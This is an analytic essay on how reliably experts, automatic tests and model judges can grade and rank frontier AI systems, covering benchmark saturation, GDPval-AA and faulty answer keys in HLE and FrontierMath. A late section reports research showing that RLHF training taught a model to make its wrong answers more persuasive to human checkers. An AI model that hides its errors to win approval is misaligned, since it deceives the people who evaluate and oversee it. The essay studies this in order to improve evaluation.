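An automatic score is most trustworthy when the question is narrow and the grader has something definite to compare the work with. Examples are whether a function returns the right values, or whether a proof is as complete as a known solution. Someone still has to check the tests or the answer key, since these contain mistakes too. Whether code is fit to merge or business advice is good depends partly on standards that nobody has fully written down, so automatic scores for these need regular checks against expert judgement.

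How accurate the score must be depends on its use. A lenient grader is good enough for choosing between two very different systems, but someone who will merge every patch that passes needs to know what share of the passes are wrong. A company that trains a model to raise the score needs an even more accurate grader, because training rewards whatever mistakes the grader tends to miss.

It is useful to check whether experts agree before building an automatic grader. If two specialists usually give the same verdict for the same reasons, someone can probably write those reasons down as tests or rubric points. If they disagree because they hold different professional standards, the grader's builders will have to choose one, and readers won't see that choice in the score.

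Evaluators can also use automatic tests to filter outputs before experts review them. Of the 15 patches that METR's staff reviewed in 2025, the tests would have filtered out eleven, none of which the reviewers would have merged. The reviewers could then have spent all their time on the other four, checking the documentation, formatting and code quality that the tests didn't cover. On a test like SWE-bench Pro, the same filter would discard correct work before any expert saw it, so the experts would also need to review a random sample of the failures.

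## Telling the strongest systems apart

Experts who review only the outputs that passed the tests will mostly see good work, much of it from systems of nearly equal ability. Even experts who understand the work and notice every error will find it hard to rank those systems, because the differences between systems can be smaller than the usual inconsistency in the experts' judgements.

### Why good experts look unreliable at the top

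Suppose an expert grades several systems from 0 to 10, with an error variance of 1. Across a wide range of systems, true quality might have a variance of 4, which gives an ICC of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Among only the best systems, range restriction might cut the variance in true quality to 0.25, which lowers the ICC to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2.

Averaging the grades of several experts can make up for this. If each expert has a reliability of ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* experts:

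reliability of the average = *k*ρ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.2, it takes 16 experts to get back to 0.8. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the typical distance between systems, so halving that distance quadruples the number of experts.

Sixteen experts are enough only if their errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of the error variance comes from a shared taste, such as a liking for one system's prose. Averaging doesn't reduce that part. Sixteen experts then reach a reliability of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 16), or about 0.62, and adding more experts could never raise it above 0.71. Across the wide range of systems, the same shared taste would hardly matter, because the limit there is about 0.98.

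Scientific peer review offers evidence from human work, since reviewers often have to choose among good submissions. In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of the same papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran that experiment, followed up the papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The reviewers' scores predicted later citations for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere but not for accepted papers, which suggests that the reviewers could recognise weak papers but couldn't rank the good ones.

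Selection alone would produce some of this fall in correlation. Suppose scores and later citations correlate at 0.35 across all submissions, and the conference accepts the quarter with the highest scores. The accepted papers' scores would then have about half the original spread, and their correlation with citations would fall to about 0.18. A fall to zero needs a further explanation, such as chance or the influence of an author's fame on citations.

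*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) found that two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications. Erosheva and colleagues replied in *When zero may not be zero* (2021) that the study had used only strong applications. In real data on the full range of applications, they found reliability above 0.6, but when they kept only the best applications, estimates of zero reliability became likely.

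An ICC near zero among the top AI systems is therefore weak evidence that the experts can't judge the work. It is still a problem for anyone choosing between those systems, because the experts' ability to spot weak systems doesn't help with that choice.

### How many verdicts a small lead takes

Blind pairwise comparison makes the cost of closeness easy to calculate. Suppose experts prefer system A's output to system B's in a share *p* of comparisons, with no ties. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting A's lead, and accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when the two are equal. The number of independent verdicts needed is

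*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² ÷ (*p* − 0.5)²

For a win rate of 55%, this gives about 780 verdicts, assuming the expert always identifies the better output. If experts are right only 82% of the time, as estimated earlier from GDPval's agreement rate, some of A's wins become losses and vice versa. The observed win rate is then 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.18, or 53.2%. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.2, so the evaluator needs about 1,900 verdicts to detect it.

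GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes on a task that was new to them, which is a realistic estimate of the time these verdicts require.

| True win rate, no ties | Clean verdicts needed | Verdicts needed from experts right 82% of the time | Expert hours for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 480 | 870 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,900 | 3,500 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 12,000 | 22,000 |

The last row amounts to about eleven working years for one pair of systems, and few people would need the answer enough to justify that much work. If experts prefer one system's work 52% of the time and the other's 48%, a company choosing between them could reasonably treat them as tied and pick the cheaper one.

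GDPval's public set has 220 tasks. With one clean verdict per task, it could reliably detect only a lead of about nine points, such as 59% against 50%. Grading each task nine times helps less than it seems to, because those verdicts aren't independent. If *m* verdicts on one task correlate with each other at *r*, the effective number is

effective verdicts = total verdicts ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same task, GDPval's 1,980 verdicts are worth about 580 independent ones. Adding graders to the same 220 tasks can't raise that number above 220 ÷ 0.3, or about 730, so the evaluator needs more tasks.

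### Saturated tests, and a test with "no upper limit"

Automatic scores can also be too close to separate the strongest systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the review that found nearly half of 60 language-model tests saturated, counts a test as saturated only if the best systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper calls it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

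The paper measures saturation by comparing the best score on a test with the fifth best:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. The paper calls an index of 0.7 or more "high", which corresponds to a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 tests, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those were above 0.9, where the gap is less than a third of a standard error.

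These figures depend heavily on how the paper calculates the standard error. It uses the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the comparison. For a test with 500 tasks on which the best system scores 80% and the fifth best scores 77%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points and an index of 0.26, which counts as low. The paper's formula treats the test as if it had about 22 tasks, so the standard error rises to 12.3 points and the index to 0.94, which counts as very high.

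The paper's sensitivity check shows the same problem. When the researchers used the full number of tasks, the tests stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The usual formula gives smaller standard errors, so it can only lower the index. The paper is therefore a good guide to which tests are more saturated than others, but 29 out of 60 is probably a high estimate.

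Larger tests were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, since more tasks mean a smaller standard error. The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. The 31 tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed answers, so evaluators can't rely on open-ended tasks alone to distinguish strong systems.

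Patwardhan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in GDPval by using win rates. They list "no upper limit" among GDPval's advantages, since evaluators can always switch to a stronger baseline. Evaluators soon had reason to switch, because an update reported several models above 50% and a top win rate of roughly 74%, up from 47.6% in the original results (both figures count ties as wins).

A win rate against a fixed human baseline can't exceed 100%, and the differences between systems shrink as they approach that limit. We can estimate how much with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts how often one beats another from the difference in strength. Suppose system A beats the professionals 90% of the time and system B beats them 91.7% of the time. The model predicts that B would win 55% of direct comparisons with A. Detecting B's lead takes 780 clean verdicts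 if the two systems are compared directly, but about 4,700 verdicts for each system if they are compared only with the professionals.

Comparing two systems' outputs directly takes fewer verdicts than comparing each with professionals' work, even when the systems are level with the professionals. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from a 50% one against a human baseline takes nearly 1,600 verdicts per system, and the total for both is about four times what a direct comparison needs. Using the same tasks and human deliverables for both systems would reduce that total somewhat.

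Longer tasks could also leave the strongest models more room to improve. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, because it struggled to work out the missing context. Longer tasks and shorter instructions both make the human baseline harder to beat, but neither result shows that they would separate the best models from one another.

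### GDPval-AA, where models judge models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, replaced the human baseline with other models' work and the expert graders with model judges. Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version of its test, GDPval-AA, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 2.1, in which each model attempts GDPval's 220 tasks once, with access to a computer and the web. The company samples pairs of submissions for the same task, hides which model produced each, and sends each pair to one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. After an initial round that compares each model with varied others, the company focuses on pairs of models with similar ratings, because those comparisons are the most informative.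 A Bradley-Terry model turns the results into ratings, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

In November 2026, the top three entries on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* were Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,866 points, Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. On the usual Elo scale for chess ratings, a nine-point lead means winning about 51.3% of comparisons, and detecting it would take nearly 12,000 clean verdicts.

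Each rating has a margin of error of about ±26 points. If the errors of two ratings are independent, the margin on the difference between them is about √(26² + 26²), or 37 points. The gap to the leader clearly exceeds this margin only for the seventh entry and below. The first six entries are therefore best treated as tied, and they cover five models because Claude Opus 5.5 appears twice at different settings.

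Those margins cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons, not a preference that the judges share. A result from Artificial Analysis (2026) suggests why that matters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 2 of GDPval-AA, but six points higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index and about 90 Elo points higher on AA-Briefcase, another test of long office projects.

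Astra may have produced worse deliverables for GDPval's tasks. It took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have done less checking. Or the judges may have given appearance more weight than experts would. On AA-Briefcase, which rates analysis and presentation separately, Astra's rating rose for analysis and fell for presentation. Experts could settle this by comparing the two models' GDPval deliverables blind. A 45-point gap implies a win rate of about 56% for the older model, so experts who are right 82% of the time would need roughly 1,150 verdicts, or 2,100 hours.

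### Judges outside the range where experts checked them

OpenAI checked its GDPval judge, built on GPT-5, against experts on deliverables from seven models. The best model lost to the professionals slightly more often than it won or tied. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the judge agreed less closely with experts on capable OpenAI models, and they still recommend human experts for grading. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as the judge's lack of internet access. The judge's 65.7% agreement with experts doesn't validate GDPval-AA, which uses different judges on much stronger models.

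Even a judge that experts have checked thoroughly can fail when the systems improve. Suppose that 70% of the pairs in a validation sample come from very different systems, and the judge matches the experts on 95% of them. The other pairs are close, and it matches the experts on only 60% of those. Its overall agreement is 84.5%, but a ranking of the best systems consists almost entirely of close pairs, where its agreement is 60%. At that accuracy, a true win rate of 55% appears as 51%, and distinguishing that from an even split takes nearly 20,000 verdicts.

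A company can afford 20,000 verdicts from a model. The greater danger is that the judge's errors on close pairs favour one system, because more verdicts then only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Artificial Analysis' sampling method makes such bias matter more because it concentrates on comparisons between similar models. This is efficient when errors are random, but it relies most on the judges where their decisions are hardest.

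The qualities that separate systems can also change as the systems improve. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has a test of legal work with detailed rubrics. Artificial Analysis reports that in Harvey's preference studies, invented facts were a main reason experts chose one comprehensive answer over another. A rubric that mostly checks for missing content can distinguish a thorough answer from a thin one, but once every leading system is thorough, the experts' choice depends on invented facts, which the rubric leaves out. The latest version of the test therefore gives no credit for a task if the answer contains a material invention, however well it meets the rubric.

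Another problem arises when the judge is weaker than the systems it ranks. Claude Opus 5, one of the three judges for the GDPval-AA leaderboard, is in 15th place on it with 1,730 points. That rating implies that the leader's work would beat Opus 5's about 69% of the time. The other two judges aren't in the top 15.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge weaker than the systems it scores can completely reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge supplies the answer key for 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 840 right. System A gets those 840 right plus 40 more, and system B gets the same 840 right plus 80 more. B is therefore more accurate, at 92% to A's 88%. But whenever a system is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the system wrong. A disagrees with the judge on 40 questions and B on 80, so the judge scores A at 96% and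 B at 92%.

This example assumes that the better systems are right wherever the judge is right. Dorner and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, with Llama 3 70B as the judge supplying the answers for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its answers were right 79% of the time. Using them changed the order of the ten leading models a great deal, though it didn't reverse it.

They also prove that an agreement rate guarantees little. If a judge agrees with the correct scores at rate *r* for every system, it can overrate one system by as much as 1 − *r* and underrate another by the same amount. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two systems is certain to be correct only if their scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − *r*). With 85% agreement, the gap must exceed 30 points. Ranking systems two points apart would require more than 99% agreement. This is the worst case,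 and most judges' errors won't favour one system and penalise the other so consistently, but evaluators would have to show that their own judge's errors don't.

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It compared rankings from pairwise comparisons with rankings by accuracy on tasks that have known answers, and the two agreed strongly, despite concerns that pairwise comparison rewards superficial style. A model may also be able to recognise work better than its own, which would make a spreadsheet comparison less risky than the yes-or-no example. But a judge's ranking can agree strongly with accuracy across many models and still misorder the top few, for the same reason that good peer reviewers can fail to rank accepted papers. To check whether a judge can rank the top few, evaluators need experts to grade close pairs of outputs from the current leaders.

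### Spending a grading budget

An evaluator with a fixed number of expert hours can grade more tasks or assign more experts to each task. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a simulation of this choice by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. They simulated ratings of two models, one worse by a known amount, using patterns from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensive content. They tried thousands of ways to divide a budget between examples and raters.

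The best way to divide ratings between examples and raters depended on what the evaluator wanted to measure. Many examples with a few raters each worked best for comparing models with the raters' majority verdict. Measuring the full spread of opinion took fewer examples but often more than ten raters for each. About 1,000 ratings could be enough for a reliable result if divided well, but even a much larger number could fail to produce one if divided badly. The datasets concerned matters like offensiveness, on which people legitimately differ, so the recommendation of more than ten raters doesn't transfer directly to experts checking a calculation.

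The calculations above also favour one expert per task for measuring win rates, if the tasks already exist, because this is much cheaper than using three. To detect a true win rate of 55%, experts who are right 82% of the time need about 1,900 tasks with one verdict each. A majority of three such experts is right about 91% of the time if their errors are independent, which reduces the number of tasks to about 1,140 but raises the number of verdicts to about 3,420.

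If new tasks have to be written, using three experts per task becomes more efficient once each new task takes more than about three and a half hours of expert time, assuming 109 minutes per verdict. GDPval's tasks took a professional nearly seven hours just to complete, so a test that needs a new human deliverable for each task may well do better with three graders.

Choosing more discriminating tasks can save far more verdicts than either option. Suppose that A's 55% win rate comes entirely from 20% of the tasks, all of one kind, where it wins three times out of four, and that the two systems are equal on the rest. Testing only that 20% takes about 75 verdicts from the same experts, compared with 1,900 on the full mixture. The evaluator has to choose the kind of task in advance, perhaps from a pilot study with separate tasks, because picking the tasks that A happened to win would create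 a lead out of chance. The result also applies only to that kind of work, so a buyer would want to know how often such work comes up.

Model judges seem to offer another saving. An evaluator could have a judge grade thousands of outputs, have experts grade a small sample of them, and use the sample to correct the judge:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

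This removes the judge's average bias, including any preference for one system, if the evaluator corrects each system separately. If the judge's verdicts are unlimited and the evaluator weights them optimally, the number of expert verdicts needed falls by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'.

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, the saving in expert labels can't exceed half, however many verdicts the judge gives. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a judge with the same accuracy supplies the answer key. The judge's ten mistakes produce ten wrong scores. At best, it catches all ten of the system's errors but also marks ten correct answers as wrong, so only half of the failures it reports are real. The squared correlation between its scores and the true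 scores is 0.44, so it saves 44% of the expert labels. In their experiments, savings of more than half were rare, and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

Expert inconsistency also limits how much a judge can help with close pairwise comparisons. If experts are right 82% of the time, even a judge that always identified the better output would have a correlation of only 0.64 with their individual verdicts, and would reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by 41%. GDPval's judge had a chance-corrected agreement with experts of about 0.31 under the assumptions used earlier. If we treat that as a correlation, the judge would reduce the number of verdicts needed by about 10%, from 1,900 to roughly 1,700.

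Experts need to use some of their remaining time on systems that have already been graded. Arnal and colleagues warn that a second group of evaluators would give different numbers from the first, and that someone would have to check how the two sets compare. If one panel grades last year's best system and a new panel grades this year's, a difference in strictness between the panels could easily exceed the difference between the systems. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the old outputs and having the new panel compare them directly with the new ones, so that each expert applies the same standard to both.

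## When the work exceeds what the expert can check

Extra verdicts and well-chosen tasks can separate two similar systems, but only if the experts notice the errors in the systems' work. People usually expect experts to notice them because checking work is easier than producing it. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a very long number can still multiply two proposed factors and see whether the product is right. If all AI outputs were this easy to check, experts could keep grading systems far more capable than themselves.

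### When checking is easier than producing

The factors of a number are easy to check because one multiplication tests the whole claim. Some professional work is almost as easy to check. A programmer can time a function that is supposed to be faster, and an accountant can recompute a total. GDPval's graders took about a quarter of the time a professional would need to do the task, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

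The advantage shrinks as the work gets longer. A proof with 200 steps fails if one step is wrong, and a reader who closely examines half the steps has only an even chance of examining the wrong one. The fault may also be an omission, such as a missing case, which a reader could miss even after checking that every step is correct.

Even a short output can be hard to check if the expert hasn't read the material behind it. Suppose an AI system reads 400 contracts and reports that only one lets the supplier raise prices without notice. A lawyer can open that contract to confirm that it does, but to confirm that no other contract does, she has to read the remaining 399, which is nearly all of the job she gave the system.

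A claim that needs an experiment can be much harder to check than to produce. A system can write in seconds that a compound will slow a tumour's growth, but testing the claim may take years of laboratory work and trials. A biologist who reads it can judge whether it is plausible, but if the grading form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", they will probably record that judgement as one of the two.

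### A model of what experts miss

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a share *e* of a system's outputs contain an error. Experts notice an error that is present at rate *d*, the detection rate, and wrongly reject correct work at rate *f*. Then

apparent pass rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)

The first part is the correct work that experts pass, and the second is the faulty work they pass. Here are three hypothetical systems.

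| System | Error rate *e* | Detection rate *d* | False rejection rate *f* | Correct outputs | Apparent pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 0% | 80% | 90% | 11% |
| B, with subtler errors | 25% | 30% | 0% | 75% | 92.5% | 19% |
| C, with unfamiliar methods | 10% | 50% | 20% | 90% | 77% | 6% |

The experts rank system B first and C last, the reverse of the correct order. In 1,000 outputs from A, they catch 100 of 200 errors. In 1,000 from B, they catch only 75 of 250, so B appears to make fewer mistakes than A. C actually makes the fewest mistakes, but the experts reject a fifth of its correct work because they can't follow it or don't trust it.

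Graders can sometimes recognise good work in an unfamiliar form. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that mathematicians who graded AI-written research proofs found some of them correct but strange or clunky. A grader with less time or knowledge might have failed those proofs, which would have made that grader's *f* higher for that system than for one that writes in a conventional style.

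Rearranging the formula shows what the pass rate depends on:

apparent pass rate = 1 − *f* − *e*(*d* − *f*)

Errors lower the pass rate only to the extent that the rate at which experts reject wrong work (*d*) exceeds the rate at which they reject correct work (*f*). If the two rates are equal, the pass rate is the same however many errors the system makes. If experts reject unfamiliar correct work more often than subtly wrong work, more errors raise the pass rate.

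The pass rate alone doesn't determine a system's error rate, *e*, because it also depends on the share of errors experts catch, *d*, and on how often they reject correct work. Even if experts never reject correct work, a pass rate of 90% shows only that *e* × *d* = 0.10. They might be catching every error of a system that is wrong 10% of the time, or one in five errors of a system that is wrong half the time. Without false rejections, the error rate is at least as high as the rejection rate, but with them it could be lower.

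High agreement doesn't help if experts miss the same errors. Suppose two experts grade 100 outputs from A, 20 of them wrong. If each expert has an independent 50% chance of noticing each error, they will give different verdicts on about ten outputs. If instead both experts notice the same ten errors and miss the other ten, they will never disagree and their kappa will be 1. Each expert passes about 90 outputs in both cases, but a second expert catches half of the errors the first one missed when the misses are independent, and none when they are shared.

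Majority voting can make experts worse at detecting errors. If three experts each notice 30% of B's errors independently, a majority will notice only 22%, because at least two of them have to notice the same error. Failing an output whenever any expert objects would catch 66%. But if each expert also wrongly rejects 20% of correct work, as with C, that rule would reject 49% of correct work. If experts miss errors independently, an analyst with three or more verdicts per output can estimate the error rate from how the verdicts split.

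### Answer keys that experts had approved

Measuring how often experts miss errors requires someone to recheck work the experts have already approved. Answer keys are useful for this because experts write and review them, and other people can re-examine them later. They are also hard to check. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a twelve-digit number, a reviewer cannot tell from the number alone whether it is right, and has to solve the problem or follow someone else's solution from start to finish.

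Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how experts submitted questions and the makers kept only those that leading AI models failed to answer correctly. Other experts then reviewed the questions, but didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

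In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own AI agent together with outside specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions. *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post that quotes the audit, reports that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The literature supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on how one interpreted the question.

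One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it counts as noble, and that published figures for noble gases on Earth leave it out. Another question is how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The key gives one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official standard as applying that limit only to vials, and concluded that staff must use an opened ampoule immediately. FutureHouse also found slides online that could mislead a reader into the one-hour answer, and noted that AI research tools often repeat it. A system that made the same mistake as the question's author would therefore be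 marked correct.

Keeping only the questions that models failed probably made the problem much worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and the models used as a filter can solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. That leaves 190 sound questions. Nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys also survive, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing. Questions with wrong keys then make up about 21% of the test, compared with 5% of the submissions. If the models could solve 90% of the sound questions, the figure would be 34%. This share therefore grows as the models improve, unless the reviewers who check the questions after filtering are very thorough.

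HLE's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and on 15.4% across the whole test. They argue that such rates are normal for difficult material, since physicians also often disagree on complex cases. They add that the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which is close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% thus seems to come from the rule for counting errors. The comparison with physicians is a weaker defence, because they had asked question writers for questions with a single, objectively correct answer. If specialists reasonably disagree about the answer, the question doesn't meet that standard, even if the key is defensible.

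FutureHouse published a smaller set of checked questions, and HLE's makers started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep revising. The most extensive repair is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists reviewed every question, AI models attempted each one eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. When a question seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections.

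Zhai and colleagues approved 668 questions as they stood and revised 1,143. They marked the other 689 "uncertain" because they couldn't establish whether the questions were valid. Fewer than 1,143 questions had wrong answers, since some were revised only because the explanation was faulty. The scores imply that about a quarter of all the questions had a fault that could affect scoring, because correcting the test raised most models' overall scores by about 26% as much as it raised their scores on the questions whose wording or answer had changed.

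Some corrections are open to dispute. One computer science question concerns a method in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to state how often the second model accepts a piece if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware computes the two models' probabilities in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed this to always, which follows from the theory. An engineer who had watched the real system might have given the original answer, so the question should have specified whether it was about the theory or a working system.

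### FrontierMath, and what an earlier review missed

A time limit on reviewers could explain the errors in HLE. FrontierMath's errors are more worrying because its makers put far more effort into each problem. The test consists of original mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Early on, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, mentioned known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe.

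In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but waited for people to check them thoroughly before releasing new scores. The corrected version came out a month later. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the list of changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

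As a rough estimate from these figures, the second reviewers caught 5 in every 42 errors, or about one in eight. This assumes that the errors were already there at the time of the early second reviews and that both reviews used the same definition of an error. Neither assumption fully holds, because Epoch later added an expansion set of harder problems and the AI-assisted review may have applied a stricter standard. But even if the detection rate were two or three times higher, expert mathematicians asked specifically to look for errors would have missed most of them.

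AI could help here without being a better mathematician than the reviewers. If it flags a suspect step, they know where to look instead of having to check everything. A model's confidence in an answer marked wrong can also be a sign that the question or its official answer is faulty. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording and answers of HLE's faulty questions, the mismatch between models' stated confidence and their accuracy fell sharply. For GPT-5.2, their measure of that mismatch dropped from 63 to 28, as the model had often been right to be confident.

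If a reviewer accepts a plausible but wrong correction from an AI system, the new answer key will favour systems that make the same mistake. Zhai and colleagues sensibly left the final decision to experts, although experts had also approved the original keys. The team works at Alibaba, and the models it tested included Alibaba's own Qwen models.

### What a wrong key does to the strongest system

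Wrong answer keys usually lower a strong system's score more than a weak one's, because more of the strong system's correct answers get marked wrong. Suppose 20% of a test's keys are wrong and no system ever gives the answer in a wrong key. A system that truly solves 95% of the problems will score 76%, a loss of 19 points, while one that solves 50% will score 40%, a loss of 10. The strong system will appear to fail 24% of the problems when it really fails 5%, so about 79% of its recorded failures come from wrong keys, compared with 17% of the weak system's.

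Wrong answer keys can also make it seem that no system can solve some of a test's problems. In its earlier analysis, Epoch estimated that models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for them. The errors it later addressed, in 42% of the problems, would be more than enough to account for all those that had seemed out of reach. Some sound problems may still have been too hard for the models, since some of the faulty ones may have been among those they had "solved".

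The results from HLE, however, don't show the strongest models losing the most. The table gives the share of answers marked correct, first on the whole test and then on only the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Gain in points | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
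| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42% | 48.2% | 7.78 | 18.99% | 48.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95% | 46.8% | 7.85 | 20.03% | 50.16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35% | 43.3% | 9.95 | 14.44% | 52.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90% | 36.4% | 11.50 | 7.87% | 47.45% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.94% | 29.0% | 9.06 | 8.25% | 43.07% |

The two leaders gained the least, which is also true of the slightly different gains given in the paper's text. The example above assumed that systems never match a wrong key. In general, the loss is the share of faulty questions multiplied by how much correction raises a system's score on them. After correction, these five models scored within ten points of one another on the faulty questions. Before correction, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 19% to 20% on them, more than twice DeepSeek's score.

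There are several possible reasons. Some corrections only repaired garbled notation, and a strong model may have worked out what the author meant. A model may also have made the same mistake as the author, as with the ampoule, or have seen the published answers in training. We can't tell from the totals which of these mattered most. They all matter less as a system approaches a perfect score on the sound questions, because it can then gain little except on questions where the key is wrong.

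After the corrections, the models Zhai and colleagues tested stayed in the same order, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports similar rankings on the new FrontierMath, with higher scores for all models.

### Physicians with newer models, and persuasive answers

Experts checking an answer key look for faults in a fixed set of problems, but experts grading model outputs must judge work that keeps improving while their own abilities stay much the same. In their 2025 paper on HealthBench, Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI described asking physicians to write the best replies they could to health conversations, starting from answers that AI models had written. Physicians given answers from late 2024 models wrote better replies than the models had, but those given answers from April 2025 models did not improve on them on average.

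The physicians may have fixed faults in the newer answers without raising the score, because a model judge graded the answers using rubrics that other physicians had written, and improvements that the rubrics didn't cover earned nothing. Even the best of OpenAI's models at the time earned only about 60% of the available points. Physicians as a group therefore knew about many missing points that a single physician, looking at a fluent and mostly good answer, didn't add.

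Choosing between two answers may be easier than improving one. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study could still tell some newer systems apart, but a preference for one answer doesn't show it is free of serious errors. If both answers recommend the same wrong dose, comparing them won't reveal the error.

Training can also make a model's errors harder to see. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this in 2024 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF trains a model to produce answers people approve of. People judged a model's answers from before and after this training, with three to ten minutes for each. After training, they approved more answers, although the model was correct no more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems.

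In the model above, the detection rate *d* fell by those amounts. The formula shows why training for approval can have this effect. System A has a 90% pass rate, with an error rate of 20% and a detection rate of 50%. It can reach 92.5% by cutting its error rate to 15%. It can also reach 92.5% with the same error rate if its errors become harder to spot and the detection rate drops to 37.5%. Training that rewards only approval rewards both changes equally, and the second may well be easier to learn.

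The participants in that experiment had little time and weren't specialists like those GDPval or QEDBench recruited, and the models were much weaker than current ones, so the effect sizes may not carry over. Later results from Remeli and Hardt suggest that a persuasive style doesn't usually outweigh correctness, but the maintainers in *Merged, Not Measured*, also a later study, accepted fixes whose tests only looked like evidence. Neither study repeats Wen's comparison of one model before and after training, so we can't tell how much of what experts now miss comes from training for approval.

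### Where experts still find serious faults

There is a strong case that expert grading still works for the best systems. Experts often find serious faults in these systems' work, as METR's maintainers did in patches and GDPval's experts did in GPT-5's deliverables. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that in June 2026, mathematicians refereeing AI-written proofs of research problems gave the best system 6 out of 10. If these experts couldn't check the work and passed whatever looked good, they would have passed nearly all of it.

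These rejections show that the detection rate is well above zero, but not how close it is to one. Where the faults are real, they set a minimum for the error rate, which is enough for many decisions. A company that learns that half of a system's patches need more work can decide to have a person review each one, even if it doesn't know about the subtler errors.

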